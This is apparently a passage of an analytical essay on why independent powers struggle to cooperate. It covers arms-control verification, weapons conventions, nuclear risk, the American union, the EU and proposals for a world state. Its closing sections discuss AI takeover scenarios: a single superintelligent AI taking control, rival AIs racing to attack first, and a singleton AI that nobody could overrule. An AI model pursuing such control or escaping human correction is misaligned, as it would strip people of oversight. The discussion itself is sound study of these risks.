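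An agreement therefore has to reveal enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the inspecting side would do better to attack. Sometimes no level of inspection does both. In a simplified example, a state gains 10 if it arms secretly without being caught and loses 5 if inspectors catch it, so deterring it requires a probability of detection, *p*, of at least two-thirds. Suppose that the secrets inspectors learn make an attack worth 6*p* to their own government, while keeping the agreement is worth 3. That government will attack once *p* exceeds one half, which is below the two-thirds needed for deterrence. If inspectors could detect cheating equally well while learning half as much, an attack would be worth only 3*p*, and any *p* of two-thirds or more would work.

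Coe and Vaynman find that without this trade-off, two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. Even if one could quickly build a decisive weapon, perfect inspection would reveal the attempt at once. Its rival would be no worse off than without an agreement, and both would save the cost of arming while the agreement held. In the repeated arms race described earlier, by contrast, a violator could arm in secret, and no government was patient enough to pass up a good chance of permanent victory.

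Their cases fit the theory fairly well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open docks where spies could see them. They never agreed on limits for aircraft, because civilian factories could switch to making bombers and only intrusive inspection would have detected the change. Britain resisted such inspection partly because it would have exposed how few military supplies it had. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard" to France, which relied on a British promise of protection.

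Cold War talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964, but similar talks led to SALT I after satellites made it possible to count missile silos. The mobile missiles that the 1987 INF Treaty banned were harder to see. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most secret factories. The two sides settled on narrower inspections. At one missile plant, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing the design of the missiles that were still allowed.

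Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept blocking inspectors from Saddam Hussein's palaces and from the office that both hid weapons work and protected him. He had reason to fear inspections, since the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

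Coe and Vaynman's evidence is limited because they chose three very different settings and did not count every negotiation that failed. The arms races in those settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but the trade-off did not necessarily cause all of that spending. Their account of Iraq also assumes that the United States would have stayed out if it had been sure there were no weapons, which is open to dispute. Vaynman (2026), in *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that domestic uncertainty from changes of leadership or social unrest can also make arms control possible. The 1987 treaty fits both explanations, because Gorbachev's government decided that its generals were using secrecy to hide incompetence.

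A trusted third party could in principle avoid the trade-off by inspecting everything and reporting only whether a state had complied. It would need access but not an army. A world government would need the same access, and states would have the same reason to fear that its staff included a rival's spies. Military secrets would matter much less once it had disarmed everyone, but states would have to admit its inspectors while their rivals were still armed.

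### Germs without inspectors, gas with them

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and stockpiling of germ weapons but provides no inspectors. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The United States had renounced its own programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention but soon afterwards created Biopreparat, a secret organisation that developed germ weapons under cover of civilian research.

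The Soviet programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. According to Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, it stockpiled smallpox as a weapon, although the Soviet Union had donated much of the vaccine that eradicated the disease. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and foreign inspectors had no right to visit the site. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

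A stronger enforcer would not have helped, because nobody could prove a violation. Governments later spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would put defence and business secrets at risk without reliably catching cheats. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the inspections would have revealed too much and too little. Germ weapons are especially hard to inspect for because a small laboratory can make them with the same equipment it uses for vaccines.

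The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has a permanent inspectorate in The Hague. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and destroyed them under inspection. The United States destroyed the last of the declared stocks in July 2023. Only four countries remain outside the treaty. Inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants, where the host may cover sensitive equipment unrelated to the inspection. This eases the trade-off between verification and secrecy.

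Some members of the Chemical Weapons Convention cheated. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons but did not give up everything, and investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017 and 2018. In 2017 inspectors confirmed that Russia had destroyed all the stocks it had declared. A few months later, attackers used a Soviet-designed nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied involvement.

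Punishment was uneven. Members suspended Syria's voting rights, and three Western powers bombed Syrian sites, but Russia used its veto to end a UN investigation into who was responsible. Still, the treaty removed almost all known stocks, and the later attacks used small amounts compared with what it eliminated. States could tolerate this much cheating because chemical weapons are of limited use against a well-equipped army, so nobody expected a small hidden stockpile to decide a world war.

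### Eighty years without a nuclear war

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, but several incidents could have led to one being used. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In 1979 a training program made American warning screens show a massive Soviet attack. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system registered sunlight on clouds as five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he doubted that a real attack would begin with so few missiles.

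Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, doubts that Cold War false alarms made governments much more open to arms control. The Cuban missile crisis may be an exception, since Washington and Moscow set up a hotline and signed the first test ban within a year.

Eighty years without nuclear war is weak evidence that the risk is low. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for 80 years is the chance of avoiding it for one year, raised to the 80th power.

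| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 80 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 45% | 63% |
| 2% | 20% | 87% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 98% |

If the risk of nuclear war were 1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding one so far would have been nearly one half. At 0.1 percent a year, that chance would have been only about twice as high. Someone who initially thought these two values equally likely should therefore now give the lower one a probability of about two-thirds. The remaining third is on a level of risk that would probably bring a nuclear war within a century. A risk of 5 percent a year is hard to believe, since the chance of avoiding war so far would have been under 2 percent.

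The near misses may show that people and procedures catch errors in time, or that the world was lucky. If there were five serious incidents and each had a one-in-ten chance of leading to war, the probability of escaping war in all five would be 59 percent. If each had a one-in-three chance, it would be 13 percent. The absence of war is therefore evidence against the highest estimates of the risk these incidents posed, but it is quite compatible with a frightening level of risk. The record also overstates safety to some extent, because a war that killed everyone would have left no one to observe it.

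The yearly risk has surely changed too. It was probably higher in October 1962 than in 1995, and the coming decades may resemble neither year. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that about 2,100 warheads are still ready for use at short notice. Independent powers have lived with nuclear weapons for eighty years, but this does not show that they could do so for centuries.

### The race to build advanced AI

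Companies developing advanced AI also say that they cannot safely slow down alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among those companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive agreed and promised to admit evaluators too.

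Companies can sometimes hold back on their own. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) describes one case, though delaying one release is much easier than giving up the race.

Governments have gone no further. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reported that President Trump and six technology companies had signed a voluntary, legally non-binding White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) described plans for talks and a channel for AI incidents. The Korea Times reported that after the Shenzhen summit in November, Trump said he and Xi agreed that guardrails for AI were good.

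Compliance with a limit on AI would be hard to verify. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that arms control is hardest when inspectors cannot easily tell military uses from civilian ones and the technology is widely used in both the economy and the armed forces. AI has both features. Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not what its computers are doing. Inspectors with enough access to find out might also learn valuable secrets.

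Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, goes further and claims that AI is harder to coordinate than nuclear, biological or chemical weapons in eight respects. His main evidence is Russia and Ukraine's rapid build-up of drones. But countries already at war have little reason to restrain themselves, so their build-up is weak evidence about what rivals at peace could agree to.

A participant that honors the measures agreed so far, such as audits and a channel for incidents, loses little if the others cheat. It would lose much more if it honored a limit on the pace of development and the others cheated, and neither the companies nor the two governments have agreed to such a limit.

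## What happened when independent powers merged, and the dangers of a single one

In the 1780s, thirteen American states replaced a league that could only ask them for money with a federal government that could tax their citizens. Few mergers of nearly independent governments are so well documented, so the American case is a useful test of whether a higher authority can do what separate governments could not.

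### States that would not pay

Under the Articles of Confederation, which took effect in 1781, Congress could make war and borrow money but could not tax. It sent each state a "requisition", a request for its share of the common costs. Congress called its requisition of August 1786 "obligatory on the States" (the text is in DocSouth, a University of North Carolina archive), but it could not make them pay.

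A Treasury letter to the governors that year, also from DocSouth, listed $11,977,062 in requests since September 1782, of which $8,523,252, or 71 percent, was unpaid. This overstates the states' shortfall, because the total seems to include $3,777,062 that Congress requested in August 1786, a month after the count of payments ended. Without that sum, the states had paid about 42 percent. But after covering the running costs of government, Congress had only $39,032 in coin left from two and a half years of payments to put towards its debts.

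Edmund Randolph, a Virginian who helped frame the Constitution, complained that every state used the probable failure of the others as its excuse (Dougherty 2009, *Collective Action and the Provision of Public Goods*). The players in Fehr and Gächter's experiments likewise stopped contributing when others stopped. After the war, states became better able to pay but less willing (Dougherty 2000, *The History of State Compliance*).

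In *Collective Action Under the Articles of Confederation*, Dougherty used records of troop movements and of who held federal debt to study why the states paid anything, and found that they contributed when doing so brought local gains. For example, if a state's citizens held many federal bonds, part of its payment would come back to them as interest.

Sobel (1999) thinks the system's reputation is undeserved, because Congress collected a larger share of what it asked from the states than the states, or later the new federal government, collected of their own taxes. This comparison does show how hard it was to raise money at the time, but a high collection rate does not show that the amount was enough. Dougherty (2001), in *Defending the Articles of Confederation*, replies that the dispute depends on whether the states supplied too little of the goods they all needed.

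Congress twice asked for a 5 percent duty on imports, which needed the consent of all thirteen states. CSAC's *Grant of Temporary Power to Collect Import Duties* (2024) says the first request was finally defeated in December 1782, after Rhode Island had refused. Financial History (2015) explains that Congress let the states appoint the collectors in the second request, but New York would not accept the terms. In the treaty models, a clause requiring everyone to join works well if everyone gains from the agreement. New York did not clearly gain from the duty, because it already taxed goods that passed through its port on their way to New Jersey and Connecticut.

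Those two states then voted to ignore the requisition of 1785 (Macmillan, *The Requisition of 1785 and Shays's Rebellion, 1786–1787*). Massachusetts tried to pay by imposing the heaviest direct tax in coin in its history on farmers who could hardly find any coin (Williamson 2021, *Taxation and the Origins of the Constitution*). Armed farmers closed the courts, and in January 1787 they marched on the federal armory at Springfield. *Suppressing Shays' Rebellion* (Cain and Dougherty 1999) concludes that the states could have afforded a national army to deal with the revolt, but they did not pay for one, and Massachusetts had to rely on a force that Boston merchants helped to fund. At the next election, 74 percent of the state's legislators lost their seats. Free riding was therefore only part of the problem, because a government that tried hard to pay its share could lose power for doing so.

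### What the Constitution changed

The Constitution of 1787 avoided the need to coerce states by letting federal officers collect taxes from individuals. A customs officer could stop a merchant's cargo without starting a war with a state such as Rhode Island. In 1786, Congress had considered a late fee of 10 percent a year for states that did not pay it, which the Tax Foundation lists among several proposed amendments to the Articles of Confederation, but a state that ignored the bill could also have ignored the fee.

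Federal revenue reached about $3.7 million in 1792, roughly four times what the states had paid Congress in an average year from 1782 to 1786. Some of this revenue replaced import duties that the states had collected for themselves. Still, the higher authority clearly succeeded on this problem, because the new government could pay interest on its debts and the old one could not.

Its founders also had to get around the unanimity rule that had blocked the import duty. The Constitution took effect once nine states had ratified it, but only among the states that had done so. Rhode Island stayed out until May 1790, when it joined by 34 votes to 32, within two weeks of the Senate passing a bill to cut off trade with it. To create a government above the states, the founders needed both a minimum-participation clause and a trade penalty, two of the devices that economists now recommend for climate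 treaties. Independent states can use both without creating such a government.

A world government would be harder to found than the United States was. The American states shared a language and had just won a war together, and British troops still held forts on their frontier. The political scientist William Riker argued in *Federalism* (1964) that every lasting federation began with a military threat, usually from outside. A world state would have no outside enemy to bring its members together.

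Some people joined the American union for reasons other than supplying goods that all the states wanted. Williamson argues that many supporters of the Constitution wanted to stop state legislatures from printing money and easing taxes for indebted farmers. Southern politicians, who feared that a free majority might tax slavery out of existence, obtained extra representation for slave states and strict limits on federal taxes on wealth. The union did not resolve the dispute over slavery, the most dangerous one among its members.

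### Seventy years later

By 1860 the free states had more people and more votes in the Senate, and their lead was growing. After Abraham Lincoln won the presidency without carrying a single southern state, seven slave states left the union. In March 1861 Congress approved an amendment that would have protected slavery in the states permanently, but none of the seven came back. They had little reason to trust a promise from a majority that would soon be stronger. This was much like Powell's case of a declining power that fights before its position gets worse, except that the two sides had shared a constitution, a supreme court and a president.

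About 700,000 people died in the Civil War, or a little over 2 percent of the population. The same share of the world's population today would be about 180 million. The war also ended slavery, which no bargain between the states had done, so one can count it as both the union's worst failure and its greatest use of central power. Nobody knows whether thirteen separate republics would have fought more wars or fewer.

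### European law without a European army

The European Union has gone further than any other group of modern states in sharing authority without a common army or police force. It relies on national courts to enforce its law. A company that thinks its government has broken EU law can sue in a national court. The judge may ask the Court of Justice in Luxembourg what the law means and must then apply the answer. A government that wants to disobey therefore has to defy its own judges, which is harder in a country with independent courts than ignoring a foreign tribunal.

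The Court of Justice can also fine governments. In 2021 it ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day until it suspended a body that disciplined judges. Poland refused to pay, so the European Commission deducted the money from EU payments due to Poland. Poland abolished the body in 2022, but the court ruled a year later that Poland's wider changes to its judiciary had broken EU law.

Deductions from EU payments work best on members that receive a lot of money. In 2003 France and Germany ran larger deficits than EU rules allowed, and the other governments let them escape a penalty. Members can also leave, as Britain did in 2020, and each keeps a veto over foreign policy and most taxes. No two members have ever gone to war with each other, but most also belong to NATO, whose strongest member, the United States, is outside the EU.

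The EU is still evidence against the view that binding law needs a final coercive power above the states. It is better evidence that binding rules can work for trade and pollution than for disarmament, because its members have kept their armies and the right to leave.

### Does history lead to a world state?

Bostrom sees a trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and regional alliances, and says that extending it points to a singleton. He takes the history from *Nonzero* (1999) by the journalist Robert Wright, who argued that people keep finding larger groups in which they can cooperate for mutual benefit.

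Independent powers have merged over the very long run, but forecasts of a single world state depend on how one extrapolates the trend. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated in 1978 that the number of independent political units had fallen from about 600,000 in 1000 BC to fewer than 200, and he projected a world state by about 2300. If the number kept shrinking at its average percentage rate since 1000 BC, reaching one would take nearly 2,000 more years. The number has also risen recently. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and now has 193, mostly because empires broke up.

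Assadi describes a similar trend in biology, from single cells to animals to ant colonies. He also notes that no state has ever ruled the whole world and no organism has ever included all of life. Separate units have kept competing as they have grown larger. He does not rule out a world government, however, and considers how one might come about.

Governments might gradually hand power to international bodies. Assadi reports Hanson's suggestion that national elites are merging into a single global elite, whose shared opinions could become something like a government. A new religion or ideology could also unite powers unexpectedly. Someone asking in AD 600 which state might unite the Middle East and North Africa would have considered Persia and Byzantium and missed the rise of Islam.

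Conquest might become possible if one country's economy suddenly pulled ahead. Assadi estimates that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 percent to about 15 percent. A comparable jump from today's American or Chinese share could leave one country with nearly all of it. But a coalition with nuclear weapons and only 5 percent of world output might still hold off a rival with the other 95 percent, unless the rival learned to block those weapons.

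Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State is Inevitable*, goes furthest. By a world state he means a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence, and he guesses that one will emerge within 100 to 200 years. The political theorist starts from a struggle for recognition, in which people and states want others to accept them as equals with a standing of their own. Hegel thought that this struggle eventually binds individuals into a state but leaves states separate and free to fight. Wendt replies that it will bind states too, because rivalry keeps producing more destructive weapons and war becomes too costly a way to win respect. He expects the world to pass through five stages:

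1. a system of states
2. a society of states with some common rules
3. a world society
4. collective security, in which states defend one another
5. a world state

Wendt compares the formation of a world state to the growth of an embryo, which becomes an adult unless disease or death interrupts it. The argument's main weakness is that we know how embryos develop from watching many of them, but nobody has seen even one world form a world state. More destructive weapons could also end the process before a world state forms. *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* (Shannon, 2005) objects that human choice rules out an inevitable outcome.

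Even if Wendt is right, his argument gives limited support to the claim that only a world state could keep the peace. Under collective security, states would already be protecting one another without a ruler. He needs to show that this stage cannot last, but states' ability to withdraw shows only that it might not last.

### What people tell pollsters

Ordinary people seem less hostile to world government than most diplomats are. In a 2017 survey for the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish charity, about seven in ten people across eight countries favoured a new organisation that could make enforceable decisions about global risks. Farsan Ghassim and Markus Pauli later asked people in 17 countries about a world government, in *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* (2024). People were more favourable when the government was described as democratic and limited to global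 issues.

Giving these answers commits respondents to nothing. They were asked about "global risks", not whether foreign inspectors may enter their own country's missile bases or whether a majority living elsewhere may set their taxes. French and Dutch voters rejected a constitution for the EU in 2005, although both countries were founding members. The surveys are better evidence that voters would tolerate a limited world authority than that they would give it the final say.

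### Wars inside states

A single government can fail to keep the peace within its own borders. Fearon and David Laitin counted about 25 wars between states from 1945 to 1999, with some 3.3 million battle deaths. They counted about 127 civil wars in the same period, which killed at least 16.2 million people.

The comparison looks very different if it includes the Second World War, which alone killed at least 60 million people, more than three times as many as all those civil wars together. Civil wars have been far more common since 1945, but the worst wars have mostly been between great powers, which a world state would abolish.

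A world state would also turn every remaining war into a civil war. Deaths in wars between states would fall to zero by definition, but total war deaths might not fall. Civil wars tend to break out where governments are weak, so a world state would need to be strong almost everywhere to prevent them. That strength would increase the other danger, which is that a bad world government could crush any rebellion and stay in power.

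### Mistakes with nobody outside

A unified government can coordinate effectively on a terrible policy. When China's rulers forced peasants into communes from 1958 and took too much of their grain, at least 15 million people starved, and many estimates are about twice that. Officials below them competed to report exaggerated harvests, so central control made the mistake larger and harder to see.

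Bostrom lists several ways a world of separate states limits such damage. Competitors may overtake or invade a badly run state, its people may emigrate, and ideas and inventions from elsewhere may reach it. Its neighbours' success may also inspire reform, as when the prosperity of Hong Kong, Taiwan and Singapore helped persuade China's later leaders to change course. A bad singleton could not learn from neighbours in this way because it would have none.

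Rome once ruled about four-fifths of Europe's people, and no later empire came close. In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that this lasting division helped make modern growth possible, because rulers had to compete and no single court could suppress an idea everywhere. Columbus, for instance, failed to win support in Portugal but found it in Spain, while one decision by the Chinese court in the 1430s ended China's great ocean voyages. Europe's division also brought centuries of war, both in Europe and in the places that Europeans conquered. Europe could survive this competition because no war could then destroy everybody, which may no longer be true.

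In *World Government Risks Collective Suicide* (2018), Hanson compares a world government to a person whose mood changes every month and who dies if it ever turns suicidal. To live to 83, that person needs about a thousand months in a row without a suicidal mood. A world government that could put any fashionable opinion into effect everywhere would need a similar run of luck to survive.

How much weight this deserves depends on how far a mistake spreads. Suppose that each government has a 0.1 percent chance each year of making a ruinous mistake, that these chances are independent, and that nobody recovers from such a mistake. The chance that the whole world is in ruins after 1,000 years is then:

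| | One world government | Ten independent powers |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake ruins only the government that makes it | 63% | 1% |
| A mistake by any government ruins everyone | 63% | over 99.9% |

Having ten powers instead of one makes the world much safer from bad economic policy but much more vulnerable to a weapon that kills everyone. Governments also copy one another, so their mistakes are less independent and the 1 percent figure is too optimistic. Bostrom's arms races belong in the bottom row of the table, while most of the benefits Scheidel describes belong in the top row. An authority that controlled only the worst weapons could in principle keep both advantages if it stayed within those limits.

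### A tyranny without exits

Kant wanted a federation of free states and feared a world monarchy. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he warned that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, and that a "soulless despotism" would finally collapse into anarchy. Modern communications have weakened his argument about distance, since a government can now send orders across the world in a second. They have also made it easier for a despot to control distant territory, so Kant may have been too optimistic in expecting the despotism to collapse.

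The economist Bryan Caplan examined that possibility in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). Totalitarian governments have so far ended because they lost wars or because new leaders lost faith in the system, often after seeing how much better people lived elsewhere. Under a world government, there would be no foreign armies to defeat it and no other countries to compare it with. Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a worldwide totalitarian state will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years. He raised the estimate to 25 percent if any kind of world government forms, and lowered it to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries does not fall. Caplan says these numbers are guesses, but his reasoning for why they differ is sound.

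Bostrom warns that trying to create a singleton by force while others still have significant power could be very harmful. He adds that trying to prevent one could sometimes be harmful too.

### One dominant AI or several

Writers on AI have recently revived the dispute, because a machine far more capable than its rivals might be able to take control by itself. In January 2026 the AI blogger Beren compared a world with one supreme AI to a world with many. The makers of a single supreme AI must give it the right goals at the first attempt, but if there are many AIs and none can dominate, their makers can learn from failures and do better with the next. Beren argues that researchers in 2015 would not have known where to begin with GPT-4, but a few years of trial and error with earlier systems produced methods that worked reasonably well.

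The case for one AI comes from Bostrom's worry that selection pressure could favour systems that devote no resources to helping people. Beren accepts this danger. He also thinks a few rogue systems could be contained, as criminals are, but only if attack is not much easier than defence.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that several powers would be safer than one. They imagine that each new superintelligent system has a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values. A single ruler would then be safe one time in ten, while in a large population about a tenth of the systems would be friendly and might form alliances. With 20 systems, the chance that at least one is friendly is about 88 percent. But companies train their systems in similar ways, so a flaw in one may well appear in the others. A friendly minority would also be of little use if the majority could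 destroy it, and people might die in a long war between machines even if some of the machines were defending them. The philosophers acknowledge this last risk but still favor several powers.

In their model, only the leader would survive if it could attack before its rival had built a defence. If the leader needs 30 days to prepare a decisive attack, and its rival starts 15 days later and needs 3 days to build a defence, the rival is ready on day 18 and both survive. If the rival starts 60 days later, its defence comes too late. Beren doubts that a short lead would be decisive, because new models take three to six months to train and a developer a few months ahead could complete only one or two rounds of improvement before others caught up.

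Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state close to an AI monopoly should expect rivals to sabotage its project, and that fear of sabotage could deter every state from trying. This would preserve several powers through threats rather than agreement, with the risk that one of them miscalculates.

### Keeping a single power within limits

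Defenders of a singleton can answer that a constitution would restrain it. In the United States, courts, elections and state governments do most to enforce the constitution, with no foreign power involved. A world federation could have all three. But such restraints sometimes fail. The German constitution did not stop Hitler in 1933, and foreign armies eventually removed him. Limits that hold may also protect the wrong thing, as the American limits on federal taxes protected slavery.

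Bostrom replies that people too readily picture a singleton as an enormous bureaucracy that is slow, meddling and always seeking more power. He suggests that a superintelligent machine might only guarantee security and a few background conditions, so quietly that people would hardly notice it. This would remove much of the everyday burden of world government. But if people disagreed with the machine about what security required, nobody could overrule it.

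He also proposes that a good singleton could deliberately keep many different societies within it. People could move between them and compare the results, which would restore some of what independent states provide. But these societies would exist by permission, and a bad ruler could withdraw it, so the safeguard is weakest when people would need it. Societies that compete for people and wealth are also subject to selection pressure, which is one of the things Bostrom wants a singleton to control. The centre would have to allow enough competition to expose bad government while preventing the kind that erodes what people value. It would have to judge the difference without any outside check on its performance.
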